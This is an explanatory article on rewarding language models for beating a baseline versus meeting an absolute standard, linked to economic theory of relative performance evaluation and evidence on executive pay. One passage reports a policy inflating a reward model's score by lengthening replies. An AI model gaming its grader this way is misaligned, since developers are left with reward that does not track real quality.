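# Rewarding improvement over a baseline model versus rewarding absolute correctness

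## The two kinds of training signal

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act and scoring what it does. The score can compare a result with a fixed standard that does not depend on how anyone else performs, such as the correct answer to a sum, a pass mark or a set of software tests. Alternatively, it can compare the result with that of a reference agent, meaning another model, person or group attempting the same task, and credit the learner for the amount by which it did better. Employers face the same choice when they base a bonus on an employee's sales or on how those sales compare with colleagues' sales. Economists call the comparative approach relative performance evaluation. A well-known guide to when it makes sense is Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, under which an incentive contract should include a further signal if it adds information about what the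 agent did.

Comparing a model with a baseline removes some of the luck from its score. It can also hide the model's mistakes if the baseline makes them too. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the case.

### How a score changes a model

A language model gives a probability to each possible answer to a question, and the rule that sets those probabilities is its policy. In each round of training, the model draws one or more answers to a prompt from its current policy, and a grader scores each answer. The grader may be a program that checks the result, a person, or a reward model, which is a separate model trained, usually on human comparisons, to score outputs. The training algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters to make the better-scored answers more likely, and the next round of answers comes from the changed policy. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's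 record of such training runs on a handful of processors, stresses that this process can only reshape attempts the model already makes, because an answer that the model never produces is never scored.

Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook on training language models from human feedback, gives the basic update in a form that goes back to a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE. In simplified notation:

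Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer the model sampled, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gave to that answer. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters θ to make the answer more likely, and α is a step size. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b from the reward r, and the difference r − b is called the advantage. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the change depends on the size of the advantage.

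In this formula, b determines whether scoring is absolute or relative. It can be a constant, such as a pass mark, or a reference agent's score on the same prompt. Without b, the reward is hard to interpret. Verma gives the example of a reward of 0.7, which is excellent on a question that most attempts get wrong and poor on one that almost any attempt gets right.

### Three prompts

Suppose a grader marks answers out of ten, and the reference agent is a frozen earlier version of the learner. The learner and the reference agent each answer an easy prompt, a hard prompt, and a question about a medicine, for which they recommend the same wrong dose.

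| Prompt | Learner | Reference | Learner minus reference | Learner minus a pass mark of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 8 | −1 | +2 |
| Hard | 4 | 2 | +2 | −1 |
| Drug dose | 1 | 1 | 0 | −4 |

The answer to the easy prompt has the higher absolute score, but the answer to the hard prompt has the higher difference from the predecessor's score. The differences seem the better guide here, because the learner doubled its predecessor's score on the hard prompt and did slightly worse than its predecessor on the easy one. The absolute scores obscure both changes because they also depend on how difficult each prompt is. Difficulty is a common shock, an influence outside the agents' control that moves both scores together. A harsh marker is another common shock. If the marker takes one more point off every answer to the hard prompt, the scores fall to 3 and 1, but the difference is still 2.

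On the drug question, the same subtraction keeps the learner from correcting its mistake. The difference is zero, so the update is zero, and the wrong dose remains exactly as likely as before. The pass mark would have made it much less likely. This is a shared error, a mistake that the learner and the reference both make and that the learner could have avoided. A common shock, such as a question nobody could have answered, is unavoidable. Subtraction cancels both because the scores don't show whether the learner could have avoided the mistake, for example by reading a dosing label available to anyone.

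Under the comparison, the wrong dose persists only as long as the learner produces nothing better. If its next attempt gives the right dose and earns a 10, the difference is +9, and training will strongly reinforce that answer. The fixed standard helps only if the grader scores the dose correctly. A reward model that makes the same error might give both answers a 9. Measured against the pass mark, the wrong dose would then earn +4 and become more likely, whereas the comparison would give it 0 and leave its likelihood unchanged.

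Errors of this kind are common. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, asking each question five times. One model approved taking 2,000 mg of acetaminophen at once, twice a day, which stays within the daily limit of 4,000 mg but exceeds the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. On average, 80 to 94 percent of a model's five answers to a question agreed with its most frequent answer, but that answer was correct for only 45 to 62 percent of questions. A reference made up of the learner's own other attempts would therefore often have contained the same mistake.

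Using a different model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third for random picking. More accurate models agreed on errors more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87 percent agreement, and a majority vote of 15 models scored below the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer, but it still seems unsafe to assume that a second model's errors are independent of the learner's.

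### How much noise the comparison removes

Not all luck is common to both agents. A model that answers the same question twice may succeed once and fail once, and this individual noise does not cancel. Subtracting a reference in fact brings in the reference's own luck. The standard formula, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies to comparisons between AI systems, makes the balance explicit for a learner's score L and a reference's score R:

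Var(L − R) = Var(L) + Var(R) − 2 Cov(L, R)

Subtracting the reference agent's score from the learner's gives a less noisy signal than the learner's score alone only if twice the covariance of the two scores exceeds the variance of the reference's score. If the two scores have equal variance, their correlation must be above one half.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that across many benchmarks, with one answer per question, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was close to the variance of one model's score alone. Subtracting the score of a single answer from another model therefore reduces noise very little compared with using the learner's own score, because it removes the variation due to question difficulty but adds a roughly equal amount from chance in the reference's answer. Averaging over several answers reduces the noise much more.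 On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems would need to differ by 11 percentage points to rule out chance at the usual level if each faced a different set of problems. The required gap falls to 8 points on the same problems, and to between 2 and 4 when several answers are averaged for each problem. Wang measured test results, not training updates, but the arithmetic of a difference is the same, which suggests that a good reference score is an average over many attempts.

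### Where the reference comes from

The frozen earlier model in the example has the advantage of not changing during training. A difference of +2 therefore means the same thing at the end as at the start, at least if the grader has not changed either.

Developers more often use the learner's own recent record as the baseline. The simplest baselines in the RLHF Book are the average reward over a batch of prompts and a moving average over time. These correct for a grader who is consistently generous or severe, but not for the difficulty of a particular prompt. The learner's three scores given above have a mean of 4, and subtracting it gives +3, 0 and −3, which leaves their order unchanged. Correcting for difficulty requires a baseline specific to the prompt. One method surveyed in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) keeps separate running statistics for each prompt. Another common method is to train a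 critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward the current policy will earn.

A third source is the learner's other attempts at the same prompt. In Verma's example, four attempts at a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so the correct attempts get a positive advantage and the wrong ones a negative advantage. The question's difficulty cancels out because it is the same for all four attempts. If the attempts had all been right or all been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the learner would have learned nothing from them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) meet the same problem in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, where they train a reward model on a learner's answers. They use the learner's expected score on a prompt to divide relatively good answers from relatively bad ones, and they discard any prompt whose answers all fall on one side.

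The baseline can also be another agent, such as a rival worker, another company's model, or a human author. It can also combine sources. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a method that adds an answer from the training data to the learner's own group of attempts, which raises the average that each attempt has to beat.

Technical papers also use "reference model" for something different. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as a frozen snapshot, typically from just before reinforcement learning begins, whose probabilities the algorithm compares with the learner's to penalise drift. The penalty doesn't depend on the snapshot's score, and a learner can stay close to the snapshot without being any better at the task. The same frozen copy could serve as both the baseline to improve on and the reference for measuring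 drift, which is probably why people confuse the two.

### Three uses of a reference

Subtracting the reference's score preserves the size of the margin, so beating the reference by two points counts twice as much as beating it by one. This is sensible if a one-point difference represents the same difference in quality everywhere on the grader's scale.

When the points are unreliable, developers may prefer to judge only which answer is better. On the three prompts, this gives a loss, a win and a tie, so the two-point gain counts no more than the one-point drop. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) replaces scores with rankings within a group of attempts, because reward models' scores tend to shift and vary widely. It also adds a safeguard for cases where the ranking diverges from correctness. This can happen with the drug question. If a judge has to choose between two answers with the same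 wrong dose, the choice will depend on tone or length, and training will reinforce the chosen answer even though its dose is wrong.

*Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a model for empathetic conversation, compared this use of a reference with raw scores. In one run, the reward was a reward model's unscaled score. In the other, it was the estimated probability that the learner's reply was better than a fixed, high-quality reply. With raw scores, the reward rose quickly and the replies grew much longer, because the policy had learned to inflate its score through length. With the reference, the same problem appeared only after about 4,000 samples, so the comparison usefully delayed it but did not fix the grader.

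Treating "better than the reference" as good enough goes further than subtracting or ranking. It makes the reference a pass mark, which is too low if the reference is poor. On the hard prompt, the learner's answer scores 4 and beats a reference that scores 2, but it is still a poor answer. Comparison rewards can end up being used this way unintentionally. *Writing-RL* (2025) reports experiments in which a model earned reward for writing better than a reference text. When the references were weak, such as texts the model had generated itself, it soon won nearly every comparison. The reward saturated and progress stopped, even though the model's texts could still have improved.

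### Two meanings of stability

Advocates of relative rewards often say that they make training more stable, and the word covers two separate things.

One is low noise in the training updates. Suppose that on the easy prompt the learner is equally likely to give an answer worth 7 and an answer worth 9. With no baseline, both scores are positive, so each draw strengthens the sampled answer, even if it is the worse one. The better answer gains ground only over many draws, because a score of 9 strengthens an answer more than a score of 7. Subtracting the reference's score of 8 turns the scores into −1 and +1, so each update goes in the right direction. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the average update is the same with or without a baseline, provided the baseline is independent of the answer it helps to score, given the prompt. Many algorithms add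 a clip, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by about 20 percent in the intended direction.

The other meaning is that the result does not fall below the existing policy. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, included a test for this. As *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) recounts, a newly trained network replaced the current one only if it won at least 55 percent of the games between them. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the test and always continued from the latest network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a more lenient test in KataGo, a later Go program, where a candidate had to win at least 100 games out of 200. This guarantee is loose, because a candidate whose true chance of winning each game is 48 percent would still pass about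 three times in ten.

A low-noise training signal does not prevent a model from getting worse. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. A test like KataGo's discards some bad outcomes after they happen, but it doesn't make the individual updates less noisy. The drug-dose problem also applies here, because the opponent is the learner's own predecessor. If both networks misread the same kind of position, their games may never expose the mistake, and the candidate can pass without correcting it.

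## When economic theory says to compare an agent with others

Economists derived the conditions for a useful comparison by studying employment contracts. In the standard problem, an employer wants a worker to put in effort but sees only a result, which also depends on luck. Pay that rises with the result gives the worker a reason to try harder but also exposes them to bad luck. A risk-averse worker, who prefers a steady income to a variable one with the same average, will demand extra pay for bearing that risk. Further information that helps the employer separate effort from luck reduces this extra pay, and a colleague's result may provide it.

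### The informativeness principle

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out exactly when further information helps. Suppose the worker takes an action a that the employer cannot see. Both sides then see the worker's result L and a further signal R, such as a colleague's result. Write f(L, R; a) for the probability of this pair when the action is a. The signal is uninformative if f splits into two factors:

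f(L, R; a) = k(L, R) · h(L, a)

Only h depends on the action a, and h does not include R, so anyone who already knows L learns nothing more about a from R. Holmström proved that a contract using both L and R can make employer and worker strictly better off than the best contract using L alone if and only if f does not split in this way. The proof assumes that the worker is risk-averse, the signal costs nothing, and the employer can choose any form of contract.

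In burglary insurance, the size of the loss can be a worthless signal. If locking the doors makes a burglary less likely but has no effect on how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss adds no evidence about the customer's precautions beyond the fact that a burglary happened. The best policy then charges the customer a fixed amount for each burglary and covers the rest of the loss, however large.

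In Holmström's example of a useful signal, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine can also stop because a component outside his control fails. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. Even a very noisy signal has some value, because the employer can give it a small weight when setting pay.

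Holmström (2016) explains in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that a signal can be informative in two ways. It can measure the action itself, as a supervisor's report does, or it can measure the luck that affected the result. A colleague's result usually isn't direct evidence of a worker's effort, but it may show what conditions they both faced. The worker's own result already includes outside influences, and anything correlated with those influences can help remove them. This answers the objection that basing pay on a colleague's result breaks a common accounting rule, which is that pay should depend only on things the employee controls.

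Holmström applied the principle to several agents in 1982. If the two workers' results have no source of luck in common, the probability of the pair is the probability of L given a, multiplied by the probability of R. This is the split described above, so the colleague's result is useless for setting the worker's pay. A prize for beating the colleague would only add the colleague's luck to the worker's own. In this theory, comparison is useful only when the workers face common uncertainty. Rivalry has no value of its own, although people often defend comparisons on the ground that it motivates.

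### How much of the other score to subtract

The principle establishes whether to use a colleague's score but not how. The simplest way is to subtract some fraction of it. Suppose the two scores are

L = a + c + u

R = a′ + c + v

Here a and a′ are the points each worker's action contributes, c is the common shock, and u and v are the two workers' individual noise. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus for each point of L − gR. Economists call the colleague's score a benchmark, so g is the benchmark weight. When g is 0, the bonus doesn't depend on the colleague's score, and when g is 1, the employer subtracts the whole score.

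If the actions are steady, the earlier formula for the variance of a difference becomes, with the weight included,

Var(L − gR) = Var(L) + g² Var(R) − 2g Cov(L, R)

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives the best weight:

g* = Cov(L, R) / Var(R)

If the scores are independent, their covariance is zero and so is the best weight, as the principle requires. The weight can also be negative. If two workshops share a delivery of materials that is split at random, a larger share for one leaves less for the other, so a high score by the other workshop should raise the worker's pay.

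Suppose a worker is compared with one colleague, and each score includes a common shock with variance 4 and individual noise with variance 1. Each score then has variance 5, and their covariance is 4. Subtracting the colleague's full score removes the common shock but leaves both workers' individual noise, so the variance falls from 5 to 2. The best weight on the colleague's score is 4/5, or 0.8, which gives a variance of 5 + 0.64 × 5 − 1.6 × 4 = 1.8. This weight leaves a little of the common shock in the result but adds less of the colleague's individual noise.

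If the common shock has a variance of only 0.5, subtracting the colleague's full score adds noise. The worker's own score has variance 1.5, and the difference again has variance 2. Subtracting one third of the colleague's score would still reduce the variance, though only to 1.33. The colleague's score is informative in both cases, but an employer who must either ignore it or subtract all of it should ignore it in the second case.

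More colleagues make subtraction safer. Magill and Quinzii (2006), in *Common shocks and relative compensation*, recall Holmström's result that, with normally distributed shocks and under certain assumptions about production, the average of the other agents' results contains everything they reveal about the common shock. With n colleagues, the individual noise in that average has variance σᵤ²/n, where σᵤ² is the individual variance of one worker. Writing σ꜀² for the variance of the common shock, the comparison is between

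no subtraction: σ꜀² + σᵤ²

full subtraction: σᵤ² + σᵤ²/n

Full subtraction therefore reduces noise only if σ꜀² is greater than σᵤ²/n. The table gives the variances for individual noise of 1.

| Common variance | Colleagues | No subtraction | Full subtraction | Best weight | Variance at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
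| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 1.08 |

With ten colleagues, full subtraction is nearly as good as the best weight even when the common shock is small. The variance never falls below 1, however many colleagues there are, because the worker's own noise remains.

A less noisy score lets the employer offer stronger incentives. In a common textbook version of the model, effort a costs the worker a²/2, and the worker regards noisy pay as worth its average minus (r/2) · b² · V, where b is the bonus per point, V is the variance of the adjusted score and r measures risk aversion. The worker chooses a = b, since one more unit of effort earns b and costs a. The bonus rate that maximises the combined gain of worker and employer is then

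b* = 1 / (1 + rV)

If r is 1, the best bonus is 0.17 per point at a variance of 5 and 0.36 at a variance of 1.8, so the comparison lets the employer roughly double the incentive. If r is zero, the best bonus is 1 at any variance, and reducing the noise has no benefit.

Subtraction cannot use every informative signal. Holmström noted that if an employer considers only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones, an informative signal may bring no improvement. Suppose the employer learns that a marker was tired one day, which made the scores erratic but no higher or lower on average. Tiredness then has zero covariance with the score, so the best weight to give it in the subtraction is zero. The employer could still use the information by making pay depend less on that day's scores.

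### When a colleague's success should raise pay

The linear model assumes that luck adds points without changing the return to effort. A score of 7 in a good year is then weaker evidence of effort than a score of 7 in a bad year, so the worker should earn less for it when colleagues do well. Magill and Quinzii show that this conclusion can reverse if luck also changes the return to effort.

Their general condition is that pay for a given result should fall as colleagues do better if good conditions make that result weaker evidence of high effort, and rise if they make it stronger evidence. In one of their examples, output equals effort multiplied by conditions, plus individual noise. In bad conditions, effort makes little difference, so output depends mostly on chance. In good conditions, effort matters a great deal, so a sufficiently high output is good evidence of effort and a low output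 is good evidence of its absence. The best contract therefore rewards high output more, and low output less, when colleagues succeed.

*A simple explanation of the relative performance evaluation puzzle* (Celentani and Loveira, 2006) works out the wages for a small case with two managers, who each either succeed or fail. There is a 60 percent chance that conditions are good, in which case effort raises a manager's chance of success from 20 to 40 percent. In bad conditions, effort raises it only from 15 to 20 percent. Nobody observes the conditions, but the other manager's result gives evidence about them. If the other manager works hard and succeeds, the probability that conditions were good rises from 60 to 75 percent. If the other manager works hard and fails, it drops to 53 percent. The table shows how the other manager's result affects the evidence of effort and the lowest wages that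 induce it.

| Own result | Other manager's result | Probability with effort ÷ probability without | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Success | Failure | 1.73 | 1.95 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Failure | Success | 0.80 | 0.91 |

If the other manager succeeds, a manager earns slightly more for succeeding and slightly less for failing. The reward for success is larger in this case because effort doubles the chance of success in good conditions but raises it by only a third in bad ones. If effort had added 5 percentage points in both conditions, the usual conclusion would hold, and the other manager's success would lower a manager's pay whether that manager succeeded or failed.

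The other manager's result remains useful throughout the example. If the employer could observe the conditions directly, the average wage would fall slightly, from 1.294 to 1.280. The example casts doubt only on subtraction as a way to use such information.

How effort and conditions interact is an empirical question. Magill and Quinzii find it plausible that a chief executive hired to innovate has the most effect in an expanding economy. One hired mainly to get the firm through hard times should instead earn more for a good result in a depressed market.

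A comparison can also distort work that the score measures badly. Holmström warns that removing the oil price from an oil executive's pay would distort investment, because responding to the price is part of the job. Comparing people who work together can make them less willing to cooperate or lead them to collude, because they can influence the benchmark.

### When pay cannot fall any further

The informativeness principle is known as one of the few general results on incentive contracts. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes its influence on the study of pay, insurance and regulation. But the principle assumes that the employer can adjust pay in response to the signal, and real contracts often prevent this. An employer can seldom fine a worker for a poor result, so pay has a floor, a constraint economists call limited liability.

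Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, show that an informative signal can be worthless when pay cannot fall below zero. In their example, output is high or low and a signal is 1 or 0. When output is high, the signal gives no information about effort. Low output with a signal of 1 is a third as likely with effort as without it, and low output with a signal of 0 is two thirds as likely. The cheapest contract pays 2.4 times the cost of effort for high output and nothing for low output. The unfavourable signal, 1, would justify lower pay after low output, but pay is already zero.

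They first derive the result for a risk-neutral worker and then give an example with a risk-averse one, so the result comes from the floor on pay, not the worker's attitude to risk. If the employer's payments also have a ceiling, further information matters only near the output at which pay begins. After a catastrophe, a firm would then have no reason to compare its results with its industry's, because the manager would be paid nothing whether the cause was bad luck or neglect.

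A benchmark may still be useful for deciding where pay should begin. *How should performance signals affect contracts?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2022) finds that weak industry performance should lower the threshold a manager has to reach.

In *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, Chaigneau and Edmans (2013) argue that removing luck can even weaken incentives. They study contracts that pay nothing below a target and an increasing amount above it. If the target is demanding, a worker needs both effort and good luck to reach it, so reducing the role of luck makes effort less likely to be rewarded.

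A fixed bonus for reaching a target shows the same mechanism. Suppose effort raises the average score from 0 to 1, the target is 3, and the noise is normally distributed with the variances used above. At a variance of 5, effort raises the chance of reaching the target from 9 to 19 percent. At a variance of 1.8, it raises the chance only from 1 to 7 percent, so the incentive is weaker. With a target of 0.5, lowering the variance strengthens the incentive instead, because effort then raises the chance by 29 percentage points rather than 18. Whether an employer should remove luck therefore depends partly on how hard the target is.

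### What carries over to training

The economic argument for comparison depends on the worker's dislike of risk. If the worker is risk-neutral, as Holmström explains, the employer can in effect rent the job to the worker, who pays a fixed sum and keeps whatever the work produces. The worker then has full incentive to put in effort, however noisy the output. Harris and Raviv (1979) likewise found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral worker's actions. Limited liability is an exception, because a worker without money cannot pay the fixed sum.

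A language model in training needs no insurance, because it has no income to smooth and its developer does not have to compensate it for a variable reward. If the economic argument carried over unchanged, noise in the reward would seem harmless and comparison would seem pointless.

Noise does harm in training, but for a different reason. The worker in the economic model knows how effort affects average pay and chooses how hard to work before luck affects the result. A training algorithm has to use a finite number of scored attempts to estimate which answers get higher rewards on average, and a lucky score on a poor answer pushes the policy in the wrong direction. A comparison improves the estimate without requiring more attempts.

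This makes the statistical side of the theory more literal for models than for workers, because in training there is something to infer. Holmström points out that the best contract adjusts pay as if the employer were inferring the worker's effort from the result, although in his economic model the employer already knows what effort the contract will induce.

The variances determine the size of the benefit. The average of N independent scores has variance V/N, so an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 points needs N = V/0.01. The learner's scores alone, with a variance of 5, need 500 attempts, while comparisons, with a variance of 1.8, need 180. If every comparison requires a new attempt by the reference agent, the total rises to 360, still fewer than 500. With the smaller common shock, the learner's scores alone need 150 attempts, while comparisons at the best weight need 133 from each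 agent, or about 266 in all. A developer who can store and reuse the reference agent's scores has to generate them only once, which is an argument for a frozen reference.

The weight formula is only a rough guide to choosing a baseline. In a pay contract, a higher salary can offset the effect of subtracting a constant from every score. In training, the constant matters because the size of an update depends on the size of the advantage. On the easy prompt, for example, the learner is equally likely to score 7 or 9. The variance of the score is 1 whatever constant the algorithm subtracts, but the average squared advantage, which largely determines how noisy the updates are, is 65 with no baseline and 1 with a baseline of 8.

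Only some of the theory's limits carry over to model training. A floor on pay has no direct counterpart in the basic update, because a negative advantage can always make a bad answer less likely. Shocks that change the return to effort do have a counterpart, because the gap in score between a good answer and a poor one can differ across prompts. The scores might be 9 and 2 on one prompt but 9 and 8 on another, perhaps because the marker is lenient. Subtracting each prompt's average score corrects for the level of the scores but does not change the gaps. Whether the larger gap should count for more depends on whether it reflects a real difference in quality, which comparing scores cannot show.

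### Why a shared error looks like bad luck

The formula for the best weight contains only variances and covariances. Nothing in it records why two scores move together. Suppose that on some prompts the learner and the reference make the same mistake, and let s be the points each loses by it:

L = a + c − s + u

R = a′ + c − s + v

If s varies independently of the other terms and has variance σₛ², the covariance of the two scores is σ꜀² + σₛ², so the shared error enters in the same way as the common shock. A common variance of 4 gives a best weight of 0.8 whether all of it comes from the difficulty of the prompts or a quarter of it comes from avoidable mistakes. The more mistakes the two agents share, the more of the reference's score the formula subtracts. If shared errors add another 4 to the common variance, the best weight rises to 0.89.

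Subtracting the other agent's score also removes most of the penalty for mistakes that both agents make. An error that costs both agents 9 points lowers the adjusted score by only 1.8 at a weight of 0.8, and by nothing under full subtraction. This is a success if the goal is to reduce variance.

It is also harmless in the economic model if the worker knows about the mistake. Correcting the mistake would raise L by 9 and leave R unchanged, so the adjusted score would rise by 9 at any weight. A worker who can foresee this has as much incentive to correct the mistake as under a fixed standard, but one who has never suspected it has no such incentive. A model is in much the same position as the unsuspecting worker until it happens to produce the correct answer.

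The wrong medicine dose shows what this means for the updates. Suppose the learner gives the wrong dose, worth 1 point, in 99 percent of attempts and the right dose, worth 10, in the remaining 1 percent. Let θ be the single parameter that sets the odds of the wrong dose against the right one. The factor ∇ log π in the update is then +0.01 for the wrong dose and −0.99 for the right one. For each unit of step size, the average change in θ is

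pass mark of 5: 0.99 × (−4) × 0.01 + 0.01 × (+5) × (−0.99) = −0.089

reference score of 1: 0.99 × 0 × 0.01 + 0.01 × (+9) × (−0.99) = −0.089

On average, the comparison corrects the mistake as fast as the pass mark does. But all of its correction comes from the 1 percent of attempts that get the dose right, whereas 44 percent of the pass mark's correction comes from wrong answers, which the learner produces almost every time. In 100 attempts, there is a 37 percent chance that none gets the dose right, in which case the comparison leaves the policy unchanged. The variance of a single update is also about three times as high as with the pass mark.

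## Executive pay: are shared market shocks filtered out?

A company's share price depends partly on how well its chief executive runs it and partly on interest rates, oil prices and the state of the economy. Chief executives cannot control these conditions, but a board can roughly estimate their effect from other companies' share prices. Sabotage and collusion are also less of a danger among chief executives than among workers in one team. Gibbons and Murphy (1989), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, chose chief executives for their test because the benefits of comparison plausibly outweigh the drawbacks.

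### Two ways to look for filtering

Take the bonus of b for each point of L − gR from the economic model, with L now the company's share return and R the average return of its peers. It can be written as

b · L − b · g · R

With data on many executives, economists can estimate how pay responds to the company's return and to its peers' return, holding the other fixed. If boards filter out common shocks, the coefficient on the peers' return should be negative. For example, if a company returns 10 percent in each of two years, while its peers return 20 percent in the first and nothing in the second, its chief executive should earn less in the first year.

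The other approach is to test whether pay responds to an identifiable piece of luck, such as a change in the oil price. If luck is filtered out completely, pay should not respond.

These two tests can give opposite impressions of the same contract. In the table below, a 10 percent rise in a company's value raises pay by 2 percent if its peers' values don't change, and the company's shares normally move one for one with those of its peers.

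| Share of the common shock removed | Coefficient on own return | Coefficient on peers' return | Change in pay when a boom lifts the company and its peers by 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | +2% |
| Half | 0.2 | −0.1 | +1% |
| All | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The board in the middle row passes the first test because it pays its chief executive less when peers do better and the company's own return stays the same. It fails the second because the chief executive still gets a raise in a boom. Some of the disagreement in this literature probably arises because studies use different tests.

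### Pay for luck

Gibbons and Murphy (1990) studied 1,668 chief executives at 1,049 corporations from 1974 to 1986. Executives received larger pay revisions and were more likely to keep their jobs when their company did well. At the same level of company performance, pay revisions were smaller and executives were less likely to keep their jobs when the industry or the market did well. Gibbons and Murphy took this as strong support for relative evaluation, and their estimates suggested that boards compared executives with the whole market more than with their industry.

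Most other early work found less evidence that shared shocks were filtered out. *Executive Compensation*, a survey by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), lists ten studies from 1985 to 2001 in which industry performance, market performance or other outside shocks affected executives' pay or wealth. Antle and Smith (1986) is one of the earliest. The list also includes Gibbons and Murphy's study, which makes sense if boards filter out only part of these shocks. Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) found little support for relative evaluation among large American companies in the 1990s.

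The best-known evidence against filtering is Bertrand and Mullainathan's (2001) finding that oil executives' pay responded just as much to changes in company value caused by oil prices as to changes in company value generally. They called this "pay for luck". The oil companies they studied fall in the top row of the table.

Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, repeated the test on 78 American oil and gas producers from 1992 to 2016. They used oil prices to predict changes in each company's value, then measured how pay responded to those predicted changes. A 10 percent rise in value predicted by oil prices raised pay by 2 percent. The effect held for chief executives and their subordinates, and for bonuses and long-term cash incentives as well as total pay. *As Luck Would Have It*, their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds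 that pay was nearly as sensitive to oil prices as to other changes in market value.

Bad luck reduced executives' pay modestly. Between January 2014 and January 2016, the price of oil fell from nearly $100 a barrel to just over $30, and the chief executives of 30 large exploration companies lost an average of just over half a million dollars each in annual pay. Average pay for chief executives in the industry was about $8 million over the last decade of the study.

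Oil prices make a good test because they are volatile and largely set by world markets. But every company faces the same price, so the study in effect relies on a single history of good and bad years. Anything else that affected executive pay during the same booms could be mistaken for an effect of oil prices.

Annual pay also accounts for only part of an executive's exposure to luck. Most incentives come from shares and options the executive already holds, which companies do not normally index to a peer group. Even if a board removed market shocks from every bonus, a bull market could still make its chief executive much richer. Edmans and colleagues regard the resulting swings in wealth as the strongest evidence against relative evaluation.

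### Dismissal after a bad year for the industry

Boards also judge performance when they decide whether to keep a chief executive. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009. They divided each company's performance into a part that peer performance predicted and a part specific to the company. Both parts mattered for dismissals, whereas only the company-specific part would have mattered if boards had filtered out common shocks. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability that a board would force out its chief executive, and a bad market had a similar but smaller effect.

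Companies may differ in how strongly they react to industry conditions, in which case a single prediction for all of them would misclassify some company-specific failures as bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan checked this in an internet appendix (2014) by estimating the reaction separately for each industry and then for each company, and found similar results.

This doesn't quite contradict Gibbons and Murphy's finding on job retention, because a board may partly excuse poor results when the whole industry is suffering and still dismiss more executives in such years than in good ones. Those extra dismissals aren't necessarily a mistake, since results in bad conditions may be better evidence about a manager than results in good conditions, as in Magill and Quinzii's theory.

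That defence is harder to make for how boards treat returns close to zero. According to *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, boards dismiss chief executives less often when returns are barely positive than when they are barely negative, although such a small difference is almost no evidence of the executive's quality. Between 1993 and 2018, boards became less prone to treat zero as a pass mark for absolute returns and more prone to do so for returns relative to other companies.

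### What the contracts contain

Until 2006, economists mostly had to infer from executives' pay whether companies evaluated them relative to peers. The American securities regulator then began requiring companies to disclose the terms of these evaluations and the peers used. De Angelis and Grinstein (2013), in *Relative Performance Evaluation in CEO Compensation*, read the filings of 494 companies in the S&P 500 index for fiscal year 2007. Of those that granted performance-based awards, 34 percent explicitly tied some of the award to performance relative to peers, and on average these companies tied about half of the award's value to it. In a wider sample of 1,500 companies, which Edmans and colleagues cite, the share was 25 percent. They also cite 48 percent for 2012, but that figure covers only companies granting performance-based shares or options, so it is unclear how much the practice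 had grown.

The form of these contracts fits the theory of noise reduction rather badly. About 88 percent of the companies using relative evaluation paid according to rank among peers, and only 14 percent used the distance from the peers' average, with a few using both. Most of the companies also paid the award in their own shares, so the market still affected the award's value even though the comparison with peers removed its effect on the number of shares. Suppose a chief executive finishes in the middle of the peer group and receives 10,000 shares. At $100 each, the award is worth $1 million, but if the whole market has fallen by 30 percent, the same 10,000 shares are worth only $700,000.

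Rank-based contracts also complicate the statistical tests, because a standard regression assumes that pay rises with a company's margin over its peers, while these contracts reward only its rank. When De Angelis and Grinstein replaced the difference in returns with the company's rank, their model explained pay better, and they found substantial relative evaluation over two decades. Some of the earlier negative results may therefore have arisen because the tests assumed the wrong kind of contract.

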